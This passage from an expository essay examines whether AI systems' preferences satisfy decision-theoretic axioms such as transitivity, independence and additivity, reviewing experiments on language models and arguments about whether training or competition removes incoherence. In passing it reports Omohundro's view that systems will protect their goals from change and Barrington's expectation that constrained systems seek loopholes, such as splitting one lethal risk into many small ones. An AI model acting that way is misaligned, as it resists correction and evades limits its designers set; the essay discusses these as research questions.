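Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels of their questions, and placed some of them after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Other changes have more effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context shifts its preferences between countries. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an asset to another place in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it. Adding a third asset that is clearly worse than one of the original two can also change how strongly the model prefers one of them to the other. This violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from VNM independence. The ranking usually stays the same, so the effect shows up only when two assets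 are nearly equal.

Models' judgments about prices are less reliable. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a customer to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the customer would pay for one item. Others gave two items with prices and asked how much to add to one price to make the customer indifferent between them. Each model answered each of the 300 questions 15 times.

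If every item has a fixed dollar value, the answers to the two kinds of question must agree. Depending on the model, they disagreed by more than sampling error in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite items in 2.1% to 12.5%. The answers should also add up. If B is worth $50 more than A to the customer, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C should be worth $80 more than A. This failed in 6.2% to 68.8% of 96 comparisons. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the hotel answers by 19% to 45% of the average price, though it missed the flight and apartment answers by only 2% to 6%.

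The test assumes quasilinear utility, meaning that each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility whatever else the customer has. A customer who values a dollar more after an expensive purchase could fail the test without being inconsistent, although that effect seems too small to explain errors this large on a hotel room. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences rather than stating their own. Still, a shopping agent that relied on these estimates could choose differently depending on how its designer phrased the question. A trader who controlled the phrasing could sell the agent an item under one description and buy it back for less under another.

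### Allais and Ellsberg

Tak and colleagues tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models that reason before answering comply more often. However, their independence test is easy to pass. In one sample question, the model is told to maximize its monetary gain and must choose between winning $30 or $20 with the same 67% chance, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The $30 lottery never pays less, so even an agent with Allais preferences, which violate independence, would choose it.

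The continuity test has a similar weakness. The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rises in steps of 5%, and the model passes if it switches to the gamble only once. But an agent that refuses any risk of getting only $10 violates continuity and still passes, because it switches once, when the chance of $30 reaches 100%. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options.

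Tak and colleagues' other experiments are more informative. Without being told to maximize money, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B switched from a sure amount to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount. Tak and colleagues also estimated the model's weighting function, the w of rank-dependent utility, and found it close to w(p) = p. An agent with that function never makes the Allais choices. But the gambles offered against sure amounts had a 30% to 70% chance of winning, and Allais preferences depend on the step from 99% to 100%, where a model might behave differently.

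Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of a lottery with the expected utility of its outcomes and found that the average error falls as models become more capable. A small average error doesn't rule out Allais preferences, because a difference of about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1.5 was enough to reverse a choice for the rank-dependent agent in the earlier example. A large error wouldn't prove a violation either. The fitted scale comes from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, and an agent can satisfy all four axioms with a utility function that stretches that scale unevenly.

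Even a clear Allais pattern would not show which condition the model violates. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which someone with incomplete preferences can make the Allais choices without violating independence. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the choices can satisfy independence if an outcome includes what the agent would have got from the other option. A good test would therefore also check whether the model's preferences between the lotteries are incomplete. It would use unfamiliar amounts, since language models' training data includes a lot of writing about Allais.

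To test attitudes to ambiguity, Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with the same prize on a colour drawn from an unknown mix. The model strongly preferred the known chance. This alone is consistent with expected utility, since the model may assign the unknown bet less than a 50% chance of winning. To violate the sure-thing principle, it would also have to prefer the known chance when the unknown bet is on the opposite colour. Andrews writes that full revealed-preference tests of subjective expected utility on data from language models "appear not to exist". Economists have run such tests on people, and *Ever since Ellsberg* reports that individuals' choices are as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities are unknown as when they are known.

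### Options with several parts

No one seems to have published a test of whether an AI system's preferences satisfy coordinate independence or the Thomsen condition. The main list of outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues includes receiving a kayak, but the model is never asked to choose between a paddle and $50, and then to choose again assuming it gets the kayak either way. A sensible model should change its answer, just as the agent that wants pairs of shoes does.

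Some well-known results are not evidence of additivity, although they look like it. Mazeika and colleagues report exchange rates, such as GPT-4o valuing one Japanese life at about ten American ones. To get these rates, they fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utilities of N units of each good. Every option contained only one good, so the curves alone don't show how the model would rank a package of two. Adding the curves to predict that ranking assumes additivity. Buchanan and Foster assume a quadratic utility over an asset's return and standard deviation. In its usual forms, this utility is the sum of a term for return and a term for standard deviation, so their estimate of risk aversion also depends on an additivity assumption.

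Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 chose bundles by dividing budgets between two goods. It averaged more than 0.997 on an index where 1 means that some utility function explains every choice. This index tests for utility maximization without restricting how the goods combine. The same kind of data could also be used to test whether utility is a sum over the goods. Andrews describes a test by Echenique and Saito for choices of how much money to receive in each state, including a version with a separate utility function for each state. Replacing the states with goods doesn't change the mathematics, so that version would test whether a sum of one concave function per good explains the choices.

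The Thomsen condition needs only three levels of each component. Suppose a model ranks clinic teams made up of x nurses and y doctors, some of whom may work part-time. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Find the number b for which b nurses and 2 doctors tie with 4 nurses and 1 doctor.
2. Find the number c for which c nurses and 1 doctor tie with b nurses and 3 doctors.
3. Find the number d for which d nurses and 2 doctors tie with 4 nurses and 3 doctors.

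If a sum represents the ranking, c and d are equal. Two formulas that both contain an interaction give different results:

| The model ranks teams by | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y + min(x, y) | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| xy | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The first formula, the shoe dealer's, fails by one nurse. The product passes because a sum of logarithms gives the same ranking.

The tester finds a tie by varying the number of nurses until the model chooses each team half the time, averaged over both orders and several wordings. Repeating each search shows how much the result varies by chance, and the difference between c and d has to be larger than that variation. If the model chooses each team half the time over a wide range of nurse numbers, there is no exact tie to use. The model may have a preferential gap, or it may be switching between two rankings. The tester should also check coordinate independence,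 for instance by confirming that the model prefers more nurses however many doctors there are.

Part-time staff make solvability plausible. On a list of 500 unrelated outcomes, solvability fails almost automatically because the list contains nothing that exactly offsets the difference between a kayak and a horse. To find out whether the preferences are also responsible, one can add a component that varies finely, such as money, and see whether ties appear. If a model would not break some rule for any amount of money, no ties would appear, and that failure would come from its preferences. Neither kind of failure is a reason to call the model incoherent.

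When the parts are moments in time, the evidence is indirect. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and some multiple of it after a delay of up to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve, which gives a delay of n months a weight of 1/(1 + kn), fitted GPT-4o's choices much better than constant discounting did. With k = 0.1, an agent that discounts this way would take $1,000 now over $1,100 in two months, because it values the later payment at $917. If both payments were delayed by another two years, it would prefer the $1,100. This reversal violates stationarity, but the experiment didn't test for it, because every choice included an immediate payment.

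### Systems built to break the rules

Designers sometimes choose an objective that violates VNM independence. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, a system may maximize the average of its worst results, called conditional value at risk, instead of the average of all its results. A system that averages the worst half prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, because the worst half of the gamble is worth 0. Now suppose the system must choose before a coin toss that gives it 100 on heads and its chosen option on tails. The worst half of its results is now everything that happens on tails, which averages 4 with the sure option and 5 with the gamble, so it prefers the gamble.

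If the system recalculates after tails, it takes the 4. Foreseeing this, it would pay 0.5 before the toss to commit itself to the gamble, even though it could have chosen the gamble for free. A system that learns one policy for the whole episode, and scores that policy from the start, gambles on tails and pays nothing, like Machina's agent. However, it doesn't care whether heads pays 100 or 50, so it might give up the difference for nothing unless its designers add a rule for breaking ties.

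In constrained reinforcement learning, the system maximizes reward subject to a limit on the average of some other quantity. The delivery robot from the last section may use 10 units of energy per day on average. It can deliver 3 parcels on a route that uses 10 units, or 5 parcels on a longer route that uses 14. Its best policy is to take the longer route with probability 5/7 each day and otherwise stay in the depot, which uses 10 units on average and delivers about 3.6 parcels. An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible results, but this robot does, since staying in the depot every day delivers nothing and taking the longer route every day breaks the limit. If it applied the limit again each morning after the draw, it would refuse to set out on the longer route and would want to draw again, like the mother with one treat and two children.

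Designers often replace the limit with a penalty per unit of energy. Once the penalty is fixed, the robot is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. At a penalty of 5/14 of a parcel per unit, the longer route and the depot both score 0, and the shorter route scores less. The random policy is therefore among the best available, but the penalty alone no longer gives the robot a reason to prefer it to the longer route or the depot.

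Buchanan and Foster show that designers can also choose a language model's attitude to risk. They fine-tuned an open model to preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels.

### Violations and their costs

Andrews cites experiments in which Chadwick and colleagues (2025) exploited language models, building Dutch books from the models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. Whether a violation must lead to a loss depends on which condition is violated and how the system chooses. The last column below shows only whether the agent would lose something, not whether its way of avoiding a loss is rational.

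| Condition | What a violation looks like | Evidence from AI systems | Can a violator be exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model prefers neither option, and a small improvement to one changes nothing | Large models choose decisively, but the usual measures can't identify gaps | Not if it never accepts something worse than an option it has turned down |
| Transitivity | Majority choices form a cycle | Rare in the largest models of Mazeika and colleagues; Chawla and colleagues find patterns that equal noise can't explain | Yes, unless it refuses worse versions of what it has already held |
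| Stability under rewording | The choice changes with the description | Rankings are fairly stable; Ford and colleagues find that prices are not | Yes, if a trader controls the wording |
| Sure-thing principle and VNM independence | Allais choices, or a preference for known chances on both colours | Near-linear weighting and strong ambiguity aversion in one small model of Tak and colleagues; some risk-sensitive and constrained systems violate VNM independence by design | Yes, if it ignores what can no longer happen; not if it carries out its original plan |
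| Coordinate independence across parts | It wants the paddle only if it gets the kayak | No direct test known | Not if it ranks whole holdings and looks ahead |
| Thomsen condition | In the clinic test, c and d differ | No direct test known | Not if it ranks whole holdings and looks ahead |
| Solvability | No available change exactly offsets another | Fails on almost any short list | Not on this ground |
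| Stationarity | A preference between two dated payments reverses as both come closer | GPT-4o's discounting looks hyperbolic; no test of the reversal itself | Only if it resets its weights and can't keep to a plan |

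## Would training or competition remove the violations?

Some violations let a trader take a system's money, which gives the system a reason to change. Many predictions about advanced AI depend on the further claim that it will stop violating the axioms. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) based this claim on a self-improving AI's ability to repair itself. He argued that markets and natural selection act only on flaws that a competitor is exploiting now, while a self-improving AI can inspect its own structure and look for every possible vulnerability. It therefore has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and at the limit, he concluded, it will behave like an expected utility maximizer.

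*AI prediction case study 5* objects that an agent may be exploitable without being driven to become an expected utility maximizer. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself. This argument applies more to large rewrites than to removing one cycle, which need not make a system much more capable. But Omohundro also expects systems to protect their goals, because changing them would make the whole future worse by the system's present standards. Removing a cycle changes a goal. The professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A would have to give up one of these preferences, and the cycle alone doesn't determine which.

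Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that incoherent systems face pressure to reform. She accepts that some utility function fits any behaviour, but points out that a system's motivations can still conflict. For example, one couple might sit in a parked car because they are happy there, and another because they can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an incoherent system and its makers both have a reason to reform it, and more coherent competitors may have an advantage over it. Grace thinks that reform will usually make a system more goal-directed, because the system will then waste less effort working against itself.

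She doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence in systems that are already minimally goal-directed.

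### From a possible loss to a repair

Grace describes a bot that buys a gym membership for its user. It offers to pay $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for fewer hours than $5 would have bought. Grace supposes that the bot wants both a better membership and a lower price, but weighs them differently in different comparisons.

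For this loss to change the bot's preferences, a salesman has to make the right offers in the right order, or some natural series of events has to have the same effect. The salesman has to know or guess how the bot compares memberships and have those memberships to sell. Gustafsson's arguments about rationality don't depend on whether such a salesman or series of events exists, but a prediction about what training will remove does.

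The loss must also be worth preventing. If the bot has 10,000 users and one in a thousand meets such a salesman, those ten users lose a total of $520 a year, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. If it has a million users and half of them meet one, they lose $26 million a year. These encounters may become more common, since a salesman who discovers the trick can use it again and tell others.

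For training to remove the violations, something has to detect the loss. Suppose the bot's training rewards each exchange separately, according to whether a rater prefers the new gym membership to the old one. If the rater weighs price and hours as inconsistently as the bot does, all three exchanges earn a reward and training strengthens the pattern. If the reward depends on what the user finally gets and pays, training can penalize the loss, but the bot may learn to avoid it only with gyms and still make the same mistake with phone contracts. Omohundro's self-inspecting AI is supposed to find such flaws before they cause a loss, but searching for them also uses resources.

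Finally, the repair has to change the bot's preferences. Grace calls this the natural way to fix its behaviour, but at least three other repairs would stop this loss.

The bot could price trades jointly. Before accepting the evening deal, it would compare the final package with everything it could have had, and see that $5 for unrestricted hours beats $6 for evenings only. It could also refuse further offers once it has bought a membership. It would then miss some good deals, but perhaps fewer than expected if most upgrades are bad value. Or it could follow a plan, such as Thornley's policy of never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. Since its preferences are cyclic, the policy may require it to act against one of them, as a resolute agent does, but its user would not lose the dollar.

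None of these repairs makes the bot's preferences additive. Joint pricing values a package as a whole, which lets the shoe dealer value a pair at more than two single shoes. Refusing offers leaves the bot's preferences unchanged and only stops it from acting on some of them. A plan makes the bot's choice depend on what it has already turned down, which violates decision-tree separability.

Changing the preferences doesn't make them additive either. To remove the cycle, the bot needs only a consistent ranking of the three memberships. It could still value morning classes only at a gym with a swimming pool, and no trader could exploit that as long as the bot ranked whole memberships. Self-repair could therefore make the bot immune to money pumps without making its utility a sum over the parts of an outcome.

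### The cost of coherence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales's 2023 argument that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have significant drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. A system gains nothing from immunity to trades that nobody offers it. Even if it satisfies every axiom, fraudsters can deceive it and stronger parties can threaten it. The work spent removing its cyclic preferences could have gone into teaching it to recognize fraud.

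Bales describes another drawback of removing cycles, which arises when a system with cyclic preferences designs its own successor. Suppose the professor builds an agent to negotiate for him and removes the cycle by making the agent prefer A to C. The agent will then pay to get contract A instead of C, even though the professor prefers C. Bales also gives a reason to doubt that competition must remove cycles. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every director's preferences are consistent, and companies in highly competitive markets still use it. This is only suggestive, because boards may rarely face a cycle, but it shows that an organization can succeed without a guarantee against exploitation.

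Coherence can also require too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2022 result by Camara that agents can efficiently compute coherent choices for some simple classes of utility functions, but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of the harder functions may have to either settle for approximately maximizing it, or satisfy the axioms without maximizing its original function even approximately.

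Suppose an agent can accept or reject each of 30 items. If their values add up, it can decide on each item separately, which takes 30 comparisons. If the values can interact in any way, the best basket could be any of more than a billion. Limited computing power can therefore push an agent towards adding up separate values, for reasons unrelated to exploitation. But the sum may misrepresent what the agent wants. If it wants shoes only in pairs and adds up the values of single shoes, it will turn down pairs that it would gain from buying, even though its choices are coherent.

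### A constraint that training can preserve

Designers may also want a system to keep a violation. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute constraints, such as a duty not to kill that no amount of good can outweigh. Since almost every act carries some risk of killing someone, he counts a small enough risk as zero, and the system then decides by expected value.

Barrington shows that this breaks the sure-thing principle. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If it isn't, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Suppose that killing one person counts as −1 and that Ronnie rounds to the nearest tenth. The 1% risk of killing Amber counts as −0.01, which rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger to prevent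 the other deaths. But he would no longer want to pull it once he learned whether the loaded chamber was in position. If it was, he would have a duty not to pull the trigger, and if it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber.

Like the agents that violate independence, Ronnie might pay to avoid information, in his case about which chamber is in position. Barrington replies that exploitation arguments judge agents by their outcomes, while an absolutist also cares about duties. This explains why Ronnie would refuse to kill one person to save many, but it is a less convincing defence of paying to avoid information, because he would be paying to stay ignorant so that he could do what his duty would otherwise forbid.

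Barrington has a better argument, which is that training need not remove a constraint against unacceptable risks. Consider a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. The reward used in training could penalize a system for prescribing it even when the patient survives. Breaking the constraint would then not increase reward, even where keeping it leads to a worse outcome, so training would not push the system to drop it. Barrington also suggests combining one module that maximizes reward with another that vetoes unacceptable risks. The first module would learn that forbidden acts earn it no reward, because the second would block them.

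This answers the claim that optimization must remove such violations, but the constraint may still fail for other reasons. Barrington expects systems to look for loopholes in their duties, and rounding creates an obvious one. Instead of one act that is certain to kill someone, a system could perform 100 acts that each carry a 1% risk of doing so. To prevent this, he suggests that the system round more finely once it has taken some risk. Its permitted acts would then depend on its past acts, so this fix conflicts with decision-tree separability too.

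### When markets protect inconsistent agents

Competition, which is supposed to punish incoherent agents, can also protect them. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines somebody who believes that an apple will save his life and values it at $10 million. In a competitive market he pays the same price as everyone else. A farmer can overcharge him only if he thinks that this farmer's apples alone will save him, and the farmer knows he thinks so.

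Laibson's main example is a consumer whose tastes change. On each day, she counts the logarithm of that day's consumption in full and that of every later day at half weight. On Monday, she therefore gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight, and she wrongly expects to do so on Tuesday as well. She starts with 3 units for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday:

| | One trader | Competing traders |
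|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After Monday's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader can make each offer just good enough for her to accept, and she ends up with less on every day. Competing traders have to offer better terms. In this example they exchange one unit on any day for one unit on any other, so when she changes her mind, she gets back what she started with. A consumer who correctly predicted her Tuesday preferences would also avoid the loss, because she would keep 3, 2, 1 even with the single trader.

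Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that, in a competitive market, a consumer whose preferences at each date are separable over time never makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, state the further condition that consumers know the current and future prices and that these stay fixed. Every trade then exchanges bundles of equal market value. A bundle with less on every day would be worth less, so the consumer could end up with one only by throwing away some of her wealth.

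Without separability, she might do just that. Selden and Wei describe Laibson and Yariv's example of a consumer who on Monday cares only about Wednesday's consumption, c₃, but on Tuesday maximizes

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂

where α is between 0 and 1. Let α be ½, and suppose that she has one loaf to divide between the three days at equal prices. If she saves all of it on Monday, she will eat it all on Tuesday. If she eats half on Monday, she will eat the other half on Tuesday. But if she throws half away on Monday, she will save the rest for Wednesday, so that is what she does. Separable preferences would prevent this waste because Monday's meal couldn't affect Tuesday's choice, and she could eat the surplus instead of discarding it.

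Additivity over time helps prevent a loss here, but it isn't necessary. Selden and Wei find other preferences, including some that aren't additive over time, for which no Dutch book exists in a competitive equilibrium even though tastes change. Consumers with separable preferences avoid the Dutch book while remaining inconsistent, so the threat of one gives them no reason to become consistent.

This protection has limits. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004) finds that Dutch books are plausible when trading is costly, but only if agents misjudge their own future behaviour. Markets can also do harm without a Dutch book. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, free trade again leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a Dutch book, because she has more on Monday, but she is worse off by her preferences on each of the three days. The protection result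 concerns tastes that change over time, so it doesn't show that markets protect an agent with cyclic preferences or one that misreads a description. An AI shopping agent that must buy everything through one seller's platform would have little of this protection.

### Consistent exchange rates

The best reply to all these doubts is that a capable agent constantly has to trade one resource against another, and it wastes resources whenever it does so at inconsistent rates, even if no trader exploits it. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball. She expects that fixing this inconsistency would leave it with a single rate, such as 12, rather than some strange new goal. She also thinks competition probably pushes agents to put consistent values on the resources they need to survive.

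Suppose an AI system running a warehouse pays $15 to save an hour of robot time at the loading bay but refuses to pay $10 to save an hour at the packing station. If it made the second purchase instead of the first, it would have the same number of robot hours and $5 more. This kind of loss happens every day, adds up, and appears in the accounts. A manager or a training process can detect it without using decision theory, and the system couldn't stop it by refusing further offers. Pressure towards consistent exchange rates therefore seems much stronger than pressure to avoid elaborate money pumps.

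However, the rate only has to be the same in both places at any given time, and it can still change with the resources the system has. If the system had more robots, an extra hour might be worth only $2 at both stations, and if it also had more packing staff, the hour might be worth $20 again. Consistent rates rule out the waste but allow robots and staff to be worth more together than separately.

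A market can make values add up in a stronger sense. Suppose an agent wants one pair of shoes, worth $10 to it, and can buy or sell any single shoe for $3. With no shoes, it buys a pair and gains $4. If somebody gives it a left shoe, it buys only the right one and gains $7. If somebody gives it both, it gains $10. Each shoe is worth exactly $3 to the agent, whatever else it has, because that is what the shoe saves it or would sell for. If the market closed, a single shoe would be worth nothing again. The values add up because of the prices, and the agent's preferences over the shoes it ends up with haven't changed.

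A capable agent may therefore treat money, computing time and other tradable resources as if their values added up, at least for trades too small to affect prices. This would help us predict how it acquires and spends them. But it wouldn't follow that the agent's final goals are sums over the parts of an outcome or over time. Even the values of resources wouldn't add up where there is no market, for example if the agent needed both a rare component and the only engineer who could install it.

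Training can produce sums over chances more directly. Standard reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its average total reward over many runs, which weights each result by its probability. A system that learned this objective perfectly would satisfy VNM independence, with total reward as its utility, even if no one exploited it. A risk-sensitive objective could instead train the system to violate independence. Whether training removes the violations therefore depends on the objective the designers choose.

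### Does consistency rise with capability?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports only part of Omohundro's prediction. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with capability, and Tak and colleagues found that it rose with reasoning, but Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size.

Further training doesn't always help. In the study by Song and colleagues, the only Llama models that violated transitivity were versions tuned for chat or instructions. Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning to control a model's attitude to risk, but that doesn't show that such training makes a model more coherent in general.

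None of these studies exposed a model to exploitation during training and then checked how it had changed, so they don't show whether the pressure in Omohundro's argument caused any improvement. A direct test would train an agent among traders who profit from its cyclic preferences. If the agent stopped losing money, the tester could erase its record of past offers and ask it to repeat the same comparisons. If the cycle reappeared, the agent had learned to avoid losses without changing its preferences. If the cycle was gone, the tester would still have to offer the goods in different combinations to find out whether their values are additive.
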